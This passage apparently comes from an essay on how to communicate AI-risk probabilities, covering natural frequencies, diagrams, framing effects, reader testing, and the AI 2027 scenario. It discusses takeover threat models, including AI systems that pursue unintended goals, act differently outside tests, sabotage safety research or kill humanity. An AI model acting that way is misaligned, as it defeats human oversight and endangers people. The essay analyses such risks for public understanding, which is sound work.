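Critics attacked the study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely. The group couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a melted core was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated its margin of error. One difficulty was that a single cause can disable several safety systems at once, so their failures aren't independent. The reviewers also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979 the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

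That March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the study's figure implied a chance of very roughly 2% that such an accident would already have happened. One accident can't prove the figure wrong, but it was some evidence against it. But the study had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of danger, and both contributed to the accident. The individual steps had been more useful than the total, and regulators still use the method.

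The commission's mistake was to allow a public version without the margin of error. A speaker who says only that AI risk is "about 10%" makes the same mistake, with far less analysis behind the number.

### Which number to give

Most listeners want the overall probability. It saves them from multiplying the probabilities of the steps, which they do badly, and they can compare it with their own opinion. A speaker should round it, because "9.6%" suggests a precision that no estimate of AI risk has.

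The steps are more useful than the total to anyone who wants to dispute the claim. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* suggests that the plausible dangers will probably turn out to be familiar ones, and it urges people to examine the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics. Nobody can do that with a total alone. Publishing the steps also lets a specialist correct the one step in their field.

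An overall probability of disaster is also misleading in a warning that asks people to act, because it already includes the chance that they will. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If astronomers were certain we would deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. The useful number is the probability of disaster if nobody acts. The commenter doubts that this number has a clear meaning for AI, since companies try to make their systems controllable just to sell them.

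The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a conditional estimate in a series of lectures. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes they will do better. Such a number is useful only if the speaker states the condition with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some forecasts twice, once overall and once assuming rapid AI progress.

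A speaker who gives a range should say what it represents. "Between 1% and 20%" may describe how far the speaker's own estimate moves from day to day, or how much experts disagree. A speaker can also show the whole spread of possible totals, as Bates's contest entry *'Dissolving' AI Risk* does by simulating thousands of chains. The overall probability is still the average of those totals.

How exact the number has to be depends on the decision. A commenter on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests first settling how much risk would change what people do. Somebody who would support strict controls at 1% doesn't need to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 15%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey that asked people how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, defined as at least 10 million deaths, and how much risk of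 one they considered acceptable. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their acceptable level. That result is more useful to a government than their average estimate would be.

A number alone doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. A surgeon who has counted thousands of operations and a researcher who is guessing about AI can both say "10%". The IPCC therefore rates confidence separately from likelihood, basing confidence on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also separates the two, though less formally. It gives no probability of its own for loss of control and says that experts disagree widely about the likelihood. As evidence, it reports that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant abilities,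 but not at a level that would let them escape control.

That is probably right for a report written on behalf of so many people, but "experts disagree" would be just as true whether their estimates ran from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 90%. A single speaker can be more definite: "I'd say about 10% by 2050. That's my judgement, and nobody has measured it. Other people who have studied this say less than 1%, and some say 50%."

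## How can a chain be laid out so that people follow it?

Researchers have repeatedly tested some ways of presenting probabilities, mostly with medical questions. Other advice that sounds just as sensible, such as putting the "if" at the start of the sentence, rests mainly on reasoning about how people misread claims.

### Counts in place of percentages

A natural frequency is a probability stated as a count within one fixed group. The invented chain has steps of 80%, 60%, 50% and 40%. A writer can turn these into natural frequencies by following 1,000 imagined futures through the steps.

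| Step | Futures still on the path, of 1,000 | Futures that leave the path here |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build highly capable AI systems | 800 | 200 |
| Operators give those systems wide autonomy | 480 | 320 |
| The systems pursue unintended goals | 240 | 240 |
| Nobody stops them in time | 96 | 144 |

Each count already reflects the earlier steps, so the reader doesn't have to multiply. The counts also show what each percentage is a percentage of. The 40% in the last step is 96 of 240 futures, and a reader who wants the chance of disaster once capable systems exist can compare 96 with 800.

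Most of the evidence for natural frequencies comes from problems like David Eddy's about breast cancer, given here as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those have a positive X-ray. Of the 990 women without cancer, 99 also have a positive X-ray. So only 8 of the 107 women with a positive X-ray, or about 7%, have cancer.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined about twenty years of such experiments. It found that 24% of people solved the problems when they saw natural frequencies, compared with 4% when they saw probabilities, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). This is a large improvement, but three-quarters of people still failed. Weber and colleagues found that many of them had turned the counts back into percentages and tried to calculate with those. A speaker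 who gives counts should therefore also give the answer.

Counts have helped with harder problems too. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved four problems, some of which involved two or three pieces of evidence. They got 45% right with counts and 7% with probabilities, and did as well with three pieces of evidence as with two. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, the figures were 39% with counts and 20% with percentages. But in *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, which used a problem about internet security, counts made no significant difference.

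### From diagnosis to a chain of causes

In all these problems, people have to reverse a conditional probability. To follow a chain, readers instead need the probability that several things all happen, so counts may not help with chains even though they help with diagnosis.

Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, came closer to testing this. They asked 335 students in Bavaria questions such as how many women both have breast cancer and get a positive test. Some students read that 2% of women have cancer and that 80% of those test positive, which gives 1.6%. Others read that 200 out of 10,000 women have cancer and that 160 out of those 200 test positive, which gives 160 out of 10,000. The researchers expected the counts to help. Instead, once they had allowed for differences between students and for the order of the questions, students who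 read plain text did worse with counts than with percentages. (The raw scores pointed the other way, so this result is less solid than it sounds.)

Some of the errors with the text that uses counts may occur because the group changes from 10,000 women to 200 halfway through, and the student then has to go back to the 10,000. A speaker can avoid this by counting out of the same total at every step, as in 800, then 480, then 240, then 96 of the 1,000.

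Counts may still help speakers to notice that two steps are connected. Stegmüller and colleagues discuss the case of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two babies died. The court heard that the chance of an unexplained cot death was about 1 in 8,500, and multiplied that by itself to get about 1 in 72 million for two deaths. It convicted her of murder, and she spent three years in prison. But a second cot death in a family is roughly four times as likely after a first. Suppose someone had asked the question in counts: of 8,500 families who have already lost one baby this way, how many will lose another? Multiplying as the court did gives one family, while the better estimate is about four. The question itself draws attention to what those families might have in common. (The corrected probability is still tiny, so this mistake can't be the only reason the court got it wrong.)

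The same question is useful to someone estimating a chain about AI. It is harder to give a careless answer to "Of the 240 futures in which systems with wide autonomy pursue unintended goals, in how many does somebody stop them?" than to "How likely are we to stop a rogue AI?"

### Trees and dots

Diagrams can help a good deal, but their content matters. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier (2015) gave 259 school students aged 16 to 18 two problems like the breast-cancer one. Some saw only text, and others also saw a tree diagram or a two-by-two table. The figures below are the percentages of correct answers.

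| | Text only | Text with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 2% | 6% |
| Counts | 26% | 51% |

Trees and tables worked about equally well. The students had learned to use trees with probabilities at school and had never seen trees with counts, so familiarity can't explain why they did better with counts.

A textbook tree shows a conditional probability on each branch, so readers have to multiply along the path. In a tree with counts, each box shows the number of cases that have got that far. The students tested by Stegmüller and colleagues did best with a table of percentages because it already showed the probability of both things happening. Including the answer in the diagram may therefore matter more than whether it is a count or a percentage. At each step, a tree for the AI chain should show the probability that all the steps so far happen: 80%, 48%, 24% and 9.6%, or the matching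 counts.

The tree would be a trunk with one branch leaving at each step, and the writer should label those branches. A reader who sees only 800, 480, 240 and 96 may wonder what happens in the other futures, or assume they are all fine. But listing four ways to avoid the disaster may make it look less likely. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a review of research on such diagrams, describes the results as mixed, so a drawing may not help.

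An icon array is a grid of small symbols in which colour marks the affected ones. For the AI chain, it could have 1,000 dots, each standing for a possible future, with 96 of them dark and perhaps paler shades for futures that got partway along the path. Its main advantage is that readers see the 904 as well as the 96. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on health messages, found that arrays showing only the affected symbols change how probable an event seems. The symbols should be dots rather than the human figures often used in health leaflets, because a reader who sees 96 dark figures out of 1,000 will naturally think that 96 people in every 1,000 are going to die.

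### Why "1 in 10" sounds worse

Common advice is to say "1 in 5" instead of "20%" because people can picture it more easily. This changes how people react, but it may also make the risk seem bigger.

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 patients in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. One group read that the risk of malaria was 1 in 200, and the other that it was 5 in 1,000. The two risks are equal, but on a seven-point scale the first group rated the probability at 3.8 on average and the second at 3.1. The first group was also more worried. The effect seems to depend on the number 1, since "3 in 48" and "10 in 160" got similar ratings.

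Later work confirmed the effect but found it was smaller. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the experiment five times and got a statistically significant result only twice. When they pooled their results with the earlier ones, the difference was modest but clearly above zero, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence as strong, based on 22 findings.

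Pighin and colleagues also tried to remove the effect. They told people to imagine drawing a ball from a jar with 199 white balls and 1 red one, or 995 white and 5 red, but "1 in 200" still seemed likelier than "5 in 1,000". An icon array worked better. Without one, people rated a risk of "1 in 10" at 7.4 on an eleven-point scale and "10 in 100" at 5.6, but with one, the ratings were 5.9 and 6.0. If the picture gives people a fairer impression, "1 in 10" makes a risk sound bigger than it is.

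The evidence is less consistent on whether "100 in 1,000" sounds worse than "10%". Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people react to the two in the same way. However, in three of four scenarios in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought side effects were more likely when they read counts instead of percentages. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* cites an older experiment in which readers judged patients to be more dangerous when told that ten of every 100 would commit an act of violence than when told of a 10% chance. One explanation is that a count makes people picture the violent patients. A count of futures in which humanity loses control might have a similar effect, so a speaker shouldn't assume that counts are neutral.

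Changing denominators also make the totals in a chain hard to compare. In the smallest whole numbers, the four running totals are 4 in 5, 12 in 25, 6 in 25 and 12 in 125. Few readers could tell at a glance whether 12 in 125 is more or less than 6 in 25. If the denominator is always 1,000, readers can see the numbers fall. Speakers may also not notice how "1 in 10" sounds to other people. When Pighin and colleagues gave the malaria question to 56 doctors, who use such figures all the time, the doctors rated "1 in 200" and "5 in 1,000" the same.

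### Nobody counted the futures

A critic could object that counts make a guess look like data, because "96 out of 1,000" looks like a survey result even though nobody has observed 1,000 futures.

The objection is a good reason to word counts carefully, but it doesn't rule them out. People can reason about an imaginary group while knowing it is imaginary. Stegmüller and colleagues describe an experiment by Klaus Fiedler about Linda, the supposed feminist bank teller. He had people imagine 200 women who fit her description and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. The participants made fewer mistakes, though other researchers who tried similar wording with other problems found no consistent benefit. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* also points out that the format of a number is separate from whether it describes one event or many.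 A writer can count "chances", as in "96 chances in 1,000", without claiming that 1,000 of anything exist.

The wording should make clear who is imagining the scenarios. "In 96 out of 1,000 scenarios, humanity loses control" sounds like the output of a computer simulation. "Studies suggest that 96 in 1,000 futures end in disaster" is worse, because it also cites studies that don't exist. A speaker could instead say, "Imagine 1,000 ways the next few decades might go. If I divided them up by how likely I think each outcome is, I'd put about 100 in the disaster pile." This is longer but harder to mistake for a measurement. Rounding 96 to "about 100" also helps, because the exact figure sounds like a count rather than a judgement. A table of steps can keep the unrounded figures so that readers can check the arithmetic, with a note that they are only as good as the guesses behind them.

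Even careful wording can't show how unsure the speaker is. Someone whose estimate moves between 1% and 40% would count anywhere from 10 to 400 of 1,000 possible futures as disasters, but a picture with 96 dark dots shows only one estimate. The speaker has to state the range or draw more than one picture.

### What to say first

The condition can come first, as in "if companies build highly capable AI, there is a 12% chance that we lose control of it". A listener then knows what the number depends on before hearing it, and an editor who cuts the end of the sentence won't cut the condition. Most people understood a conditional in the experiments with packs of cards, but those sentences began with "if", so the experiments don't show that people do equally well when the "if" comes last.

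An interviewer can still quote only the second half of the sentence, so a speaker who expects to be quoted in a few words may do better to give the overall probability, 9.6%. That figure already allows for the chance that nobody builds the systems, so adding an "if" would make it wrong. "If companies build highly capable AI, there is a 9.6% chance of disaster" understates the speaker's estimate for that case, which is 12%.

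There is somewhat better evidence for giving the overall result before the steps. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) told 200 people that they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from flea bites. Some read that the whole risk came from one kind of flea. Others read that it came from seven kinds, each with a probability of roughly 7 to 10%. The second group thought the infection less likely, although the text gave the same total. Most of them still answered correctly, but a minority gave very low answers, in some cases because they had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them.

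The difference disappeared among people who mentioned the 58% when they explained their answers. Those people might simply have been the more careful readers, but adding a pie chart to the text also made the effect much smaller, and it vanished when people first solved a similar problem that made them add up the parts. In another experiment, the text listed 21 ways in which a lack of vitamin B12 harms the immune system and left out the total of 96%. The effect there was much larger, and a pie chart only partly reduced it.

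The fleas are alternative routes to an infection, so their probabilities are added, whereas the probabilities of the steps in a chain are multiplied. People who average the steps of a chain will therefore guess too high rather than too low. But in both cases readers go wrong by working out the total themselves, which they are less likely to do if they have already been given the right one. Stating the total first may also stop listeners from suspecting that the speaker is backing down, because they can treat the steps as an explanation of the total.

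The result also complicates the earlier finding that naming more routes to an event makes it seem more likely. In the earlier experiments people supplied the probabilities themselves, whereas in the flea experiments they were given a low probability for each route. A speaker who lists several routes to an AI disaster could therefore raise or lower listeners' estimates, and should state the total probability.

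After giving the total and the steps, the speaker can name the step that people dispute most. In two minutes, an audience can think about one step but not four. For AI, a good candidate is whether people could stop systems that had gone wrong. The superforecasters and Joe Carlsmith disagreed far more about whether the damage would grow until humanity lost power than about whether anyone would build the systems. The speaker can then show how much the disputed step affects the total. In the invented chain, changing the last step from 40% to 10% reduces the total from 9.6% to 2.4%.

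Naming one step as the disputed one may suggest that everybody accepts the others, which is rarely true. The step people doubt most also depends on the audience. Engineers might object most to the third step, that the systems pursue unintended goals, while people who have never used an AI system might doubt the first. The speaker can only find out by asking the audience.

### Finding out what people are missing

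Counts and diagrams help readers follow the numbers, but someone can understand "240 becomes 96" and still not know why an AI system would pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a way to find such gaps and described it in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's own idea of how something works, right or wrong.

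The researchers first draw a diagram of everything that influences the risk and ask specialists to check it. Then they interview members of the public, starting with an open prompt such as "tell me about radon" and following up on whatever the person mentions. They avoid introducing ideas of their own until late in the interview, because someone who is asked "do you worry that radon causes cancer?" learns from the question that it does. After twenty or thirty interviews they usually hear few new beliefs. They then give a questionnaire to a larger group to measure how common each belief is. They write the text only after this survey, focusing on the gaps and mistakes that matter most for people's decisions, and test it before they publish it.

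Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why this is worth the trouble. It decays within days, so a house becomes safe once the owners stop more of it from building up. But some people in the interviews thought that radon contaminated a house permanently, as some chemicals do. A leaflet that gave only a clear figure for the risk of cancer would have left them thinking there was nothing they could do, and perhaps no point in testing.

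For the AI chain, an interviewer might ask, "How could people lose control of an AI system?" and listen for what the answer leaves out. Someone might say that a programmer could always delete the bad instruction, a misunderstanding that a better diagram of the probabilities wouldn't correct. Someone else might think the danger is that the system becomes conscious and starts to hate people, which none of the four steps requires.

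The method needs some adjustment for AI, because specialists disagree about most of the chain. The researchers could treat their radon diagram as correct because specialists agree about how radon behaves. An interviewer can fairly record as a mistake the belief that programmers write every behaviour by hand. But the belief that people would stop a dangerous system in time is a position in the dispute, and a text that tried to correct it would be arguing for the writer's own view.

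The speaker also has to decide whose gaps to look for. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* gives "inform people about AI risk" as an example of a goal that is too vague, because it specifies neither an audience nor what that audience should do. A civil servant who has to write a regulation and a parent who has heard something alarming on the radio will need different steps explained.

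Most speakers can't manage twenty interviews and a questionnaire, but even five open conversations with people outside the field would probably reveal gaps the speaker stopped noticing years ago.

### Asking readers to say it back

People who are asked whether a text is clear tend to say yes. It is more informative to take the text away and ask them to explain it as they would to a friend. Doctors and nurses do this with instructions about medicines and call it teach-back. For the AI chain, a tester could listen for answers to these questions:

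- What would have to happen before people lost control?
- Does the writer think this will probably happen or probably not?
- What does the 10% refer to, and by what date?
- Where did the number come from?
- If you thought people would almost certainly stop a dangerous system, would your number be higher or lower than the writer's?

A reader who can answer all five questions has understood the claim, but may still think it is wrong. The tester should ask about agreement afterwards, so that readers don't defend an opinion when asked to report what they read.

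Ingendahl and colleagues collected explanations that revealed mistakes an average rating would have hidden. They had two people read the answers of 192 participants, and for 47 of them at least one reader judged that the participant hadn't understood how to get the right result. Some had taken an average, and others had brought in facts from outside the text, such as that not everybody reports an infection, which is sensible in life but changes the question.

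European drug companies have to test their leaflets on readers in a similar way. The target in official guidance is that 90% of readers can find a given piece of information, and 90% of those can show that they understand it. That works out to 81% of all readers, or about 16 people in a test of 20. Warnings about AI don't have to meet this standard, but it is a reasonable one to borrow, especially for the sentence that contains the number.

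A small test is enough to catch the common misreadings. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a sentence in the same way, the chance that at least one of ten testers does so is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If 10% of readers would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one tester misreads it is about 65% with ten testers and 88% with twenty. So even if all ten testers understand the sentence, other readers may still misread it. But if three of the ten misread it, the writer should change it.

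### One paragraph at three lengths

The following paragraph states the invented chain in the style of many technical reports:

> We estimate an 80% chance that highly capable AI systems will be developed by 2050. If they are, there is a 60% chance that operators will give them wide autonomy. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that the systems will pursue unintended goals. If they do, there is a 40% chance that people will fail to intervene in time and will permanently lose control. Multiplying these four estimates gives a 9.6% chance of permanent loss of human control, or 12% if highly capable systems are developed by 2050.

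Everything in the passage is correct, and a patient specialist could use it. But the total comes last, after four other numbers, and is given as a percentage when the others are decimals. The phrase "absent timely intervention, the failure of which" makes the reader work out whether 0.4 is the chance that people succeed or that they fail. The passage also doesn't explain why a system would have objectives that nobody intended.

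Here is a version in one sentence:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI by 2050, though that is my own judgement and nobody can measure it.

If a reporter cuts the second half, the first half still gives the speaker's estimate, the outcome and the date, but it omits all four steps. A reader who thinks such systems are a century away can't see that this view is a reason to choose a lower number, and a reader who is sure they are coming can't find the 12%. Readers also have no reason to believe the claim beyond trust in the speaker.

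Three sentences leave room for the steps:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI by 2050. For that to happen, developers would have to build systems more capable than people, operators would have to let them act with little supervision, the systems would have to pursue goals nobody intended, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. People disagree most about whether we could stop them. The 10% is my judgement rather than a measurement.

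Readers can now tell that several things have to go wrong and which to think about first, but they still don't know how likely the speaker thinks each one is. Somebody who gives the whole chain a 2% chance couldn't tell whether they disagree with the speaker about one step or all of them. The third step also still has no support, and anyone who thinks programmers write out an AI system's goals will probably stop following the argument there.

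A version that fills about a page can deal with both problems:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI by 2050. This is my own judgement. Nobody has measured it, and some people who study the question would say less than 1%, while others would say more than 50%. Four things would all have to happen. To see how I get to 10%, imagine 1,000 ways the years until 2050 could go, divided up by how likely I think each outcome is. First, developers build AI systems that are better than people at most important work. I'd say this happens in 800 of the 1,000. Second, operators let those systems act with little supervision, because checking everything they do is slow and expensive. That leaves 480. Third, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Developers don't write an AI system's goals directly. They train it by rewarding behaviour that looks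 good, and they can't yet reliably check what it has learned to aim for. I think the chances of it learning the wrong goals are about even, which leaves 240. Fourth, nobody stops the systems in time. People might well notice the problem in testing or after an early accident, but a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently later, and a company may ignore warnings if a rival is close behind. That leaves 96, or about 10%. In the other 904, this disaster doesn't happen. In 200 of them nobody builds the systems, in 320 people keep them under close control, in 240 they do what their makers wanted, and in 144 they go wrong but somebody stops them. People argue most about the last step, where I give us a 40% chance of failing. If you would say 10%, your total would be about 2%. If you accept all my other numbers but are certain that somebody will build the systems, your total would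 be 12%. My 10% doesn't include other dangers, such as people using AI to attack each other.

This version contains every number from the technical paragraph and adds the reasons, but it is over 300 words long, and most people who see a headline about it will never read it. It is also less precise. "Better than people at most important work" is easier to picture than "highly capable" but may not cover the same systems, and two readers could disagree about which systems qualify. The single figure for each step doesn't show how much the speaker's opinion changes from day to day.

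The added reasons can also sway readers. The fourth step has two on each side, but the reasons for failure come last. A careful writer would try the opposite order on a few more readers to see whether it changes how worried they think they should be.

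## When does a story or a slogan help, and when does it mislead?

Few people will read a page of counts and reasons, so speakers who want a larger audience usually tell a story or use a slogan. A story follows one path through the chain as though every step had happened. Readers see how each step leads to the next, and they judge the last step with the earlier ones in mind, which is hard to do with bare percentages. But they see only one of many possible futures, and they can't tell from the plot how likely it is. A slogan is short enough for people to repeat accurately, but it leaves out the steps, so someone who doubts it can't tell which one they doubt.

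### Picturing an event

People tend to think an event is more likely after they have imagined it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl, one of the big end-of-season games. But the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ, so the effect is easy to miss or fairly weak.

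Earlier researchers thought such effects arose because people who had to explain an event invented causes for it. Carroll also asked some students to explain the event, but this made no difference. He concluded that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter tested events that could happen to the participants themselves. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe the results. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also went to homeowners who could soon get cable television. Some only heard about its benefits, while others imagined enjoying them.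 Almost half of the second group later subscribed, compared with about a fifth of the first. (Imagining may also have made cable television more attractive, so this result isn't only about probability.)

Imagining an event can make it seem less likely, rather than more, when the event is hard to picture. In a 1980s experiment by Sherman and Cialdini, some students read that an invented disease caused headaches and muscle aches, and others read that it caused vague disorientation and an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the second set of symptoms thought they were less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them.

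An AI takeover is probably hard to imagine, more like the inflamed liver than the headache. A speaker who tells an audience to "just imagine losing control of AI" may therefore make a takeover seem less likely. A good storyteller, who supplies the details, may make it seem more likely, though neither has given the audience any evidence.

Detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable, as it did with Tversky and Kahneman's earthquake and flood. Suppose a novelist starts from the invented four-step chain, with its 9.6% chance of disaster, and adds that a rival country steals the system, that the disaster comes in 2031, and that the weapon is a virus. If these details have chances of 50%, 20% and 30%, each given everything before it, the probability of the whole story is

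9.6% × 50% × 20% × 30% ≈ 0.29%

The novel has about a 1 in 350 chance of coming true. Readers may find it more convincing than the chain of steps, although it is 33 times less likely. They can also dismiss the whole warning when the novel turns out to be wrong. But if all they learn is that events didn't go exactly as the novelist described, the chance of disaster falls only from 9.6% to 9.3%.

Some of the extra belief a story produces can be reasonable. If a reader put the risk near zero because they couldn't see how a computer program could hurt anyone, and the story shows them a possible way, they should raise their estimate of that step. Details about the hero, such as a name and a daughter, give them no reason to raise it further.

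### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI systems take over more and more AI research during 2027. China steals the leading American company's model, and staff at the company find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to safer methods and people keep control of AI, though very few people may end up holding power.

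Lifland told the interviewer Daniel Filan in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible while still giving a lot of detail. On the most important points, such as whether the AI systems would have unintended goals, they tried to write what they thought most likely. Elsewhere they chose details they knew were improbable. For instance, they had to give the AI systems some particular goal, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10 or 20%.

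They couldn't solve this by always choosing the likeliest event. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the likeliest event each month will never include anything extraordinary, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

A realistic story needs some surprises, although any particular surprise will probably be wrong. Lifland suspects the story he co-wrote has too few. He also knew that each one would give critics something to mock.

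The authors also run a role-playing exercise based on the story. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, it begins in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The theft of the model happens before then, but the vote and both endings come later. Lifland also told AXRP that he sees a less than 50% chance that AI systems with unintended goals would kill everyone, because they would need very few resources to keep people alive. Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they published. Given these estimates, even a reader who accepts the story up to the takeover has no strong reason to accept its most famous scene, in which the AI kills everyone.

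### The year in the title

*AI 2027* sets the arrival of superhuman AI in a year its writers were not confident about. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander told readers that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the chance was 50%, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year (his mode), and because changing it "would be annoying". The other writers' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review of the story, could think of only one person involved who might really expect that pace.

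The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in each of 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance the event will happen later. The median is the end of 2029.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of two authors' median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI here as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work.

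| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland were eleven years apart when they started writing, but they had to set the story in one year.

Many readers took the title as a prediction anyway. Lifland says it made people focus on the date more than the authors had expected. Around the start of 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that the end of the world had been delayed. Inc claimed in a headline that an AI expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" and was now changing his timeline. In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman in 2027. Humanity goes extinct in only one of the two endings, and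 that happens in 2030.

The group's clarification lists the other errors. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a newer median, which made the change look bigger. Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 is nearly four years after the old mode of 2027, but his median had moved by about two and a half years. Some articles also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, because the group's website displayed Lifland's by default. The group accepts some responsibility because it hadn't shown its old medians prominently.

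AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts its median for the full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 model did, and attributes the change mostly to improvements in how the group modelled AI's contribution to AI research. Readers of those articles could easily conclude instead that AI progress had slowed down.

The authors have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the story's foreword, and the website now shows Kokotajlo's numbers first. They also check the story's predictions against events. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was about 70–90% of the story's pace and reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter. At 80% of the pace, an event the story places 24 months after publication would happen after 30 months. The match is good for such a specific story. But it covers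 only the opening, in which AI systems mainly get better at writing code, so it provides little evidence about whether they would seek power or what they would do with it.

AI 2027 invited others to write rival stories and offered $2,500 for a good one. Several stories with different endings would show readers a wider range of possibilities than a single story does. Eli Lifland, a co-author, was disappointed by the entries.

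### A slogan with an "if" in it

Unlike *AI 2027*, whose title gives a year but no condition, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives a condition and no year. "It" is superintelligence, and the book limits the claim to systems built with something like present methods. The title is therefore a claim about a conditional probability, which Yudkowsky and Soares put close to 100%. It doesn't give the probability that anyone will build superintelligence, so a reader could accept the claim and still think humanity will probably survive.

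The "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also points to the authors' advice, an international halt, which would save everyone from this danger if the title is true. The word "anyone" implies that one careful company or country can't make the world safe by stopping alone. Someone who remembers only "everyone dies" misses both points and may take the authors for fatalists, though they wrote the book to persuade people to act.

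Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treated the condition in its title differently. Bentham's Bulldog thought someone would very probably build it, but he put the chance that everyone would then die at about 3%, where the authors would say nearly 100%. He was disputing the claim the title makes. The headline of New Scientist's review denied that AI is going to kill us all, which the title doesn't claim. Someone who agrees with the book but expects governments to stop the companies in time could also agree with the headline.

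The six-word title also obscures a disagreement among people who fear AI. Lifland thinks AI systems could well take over and leave some people alive. The title combines takeover and extinction in one verb, so he would have to reject it even though he shares most of the fears behind it.

### The case for plain speaking

Soares thinks most people who worry about extinction are far too timid about saying so. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

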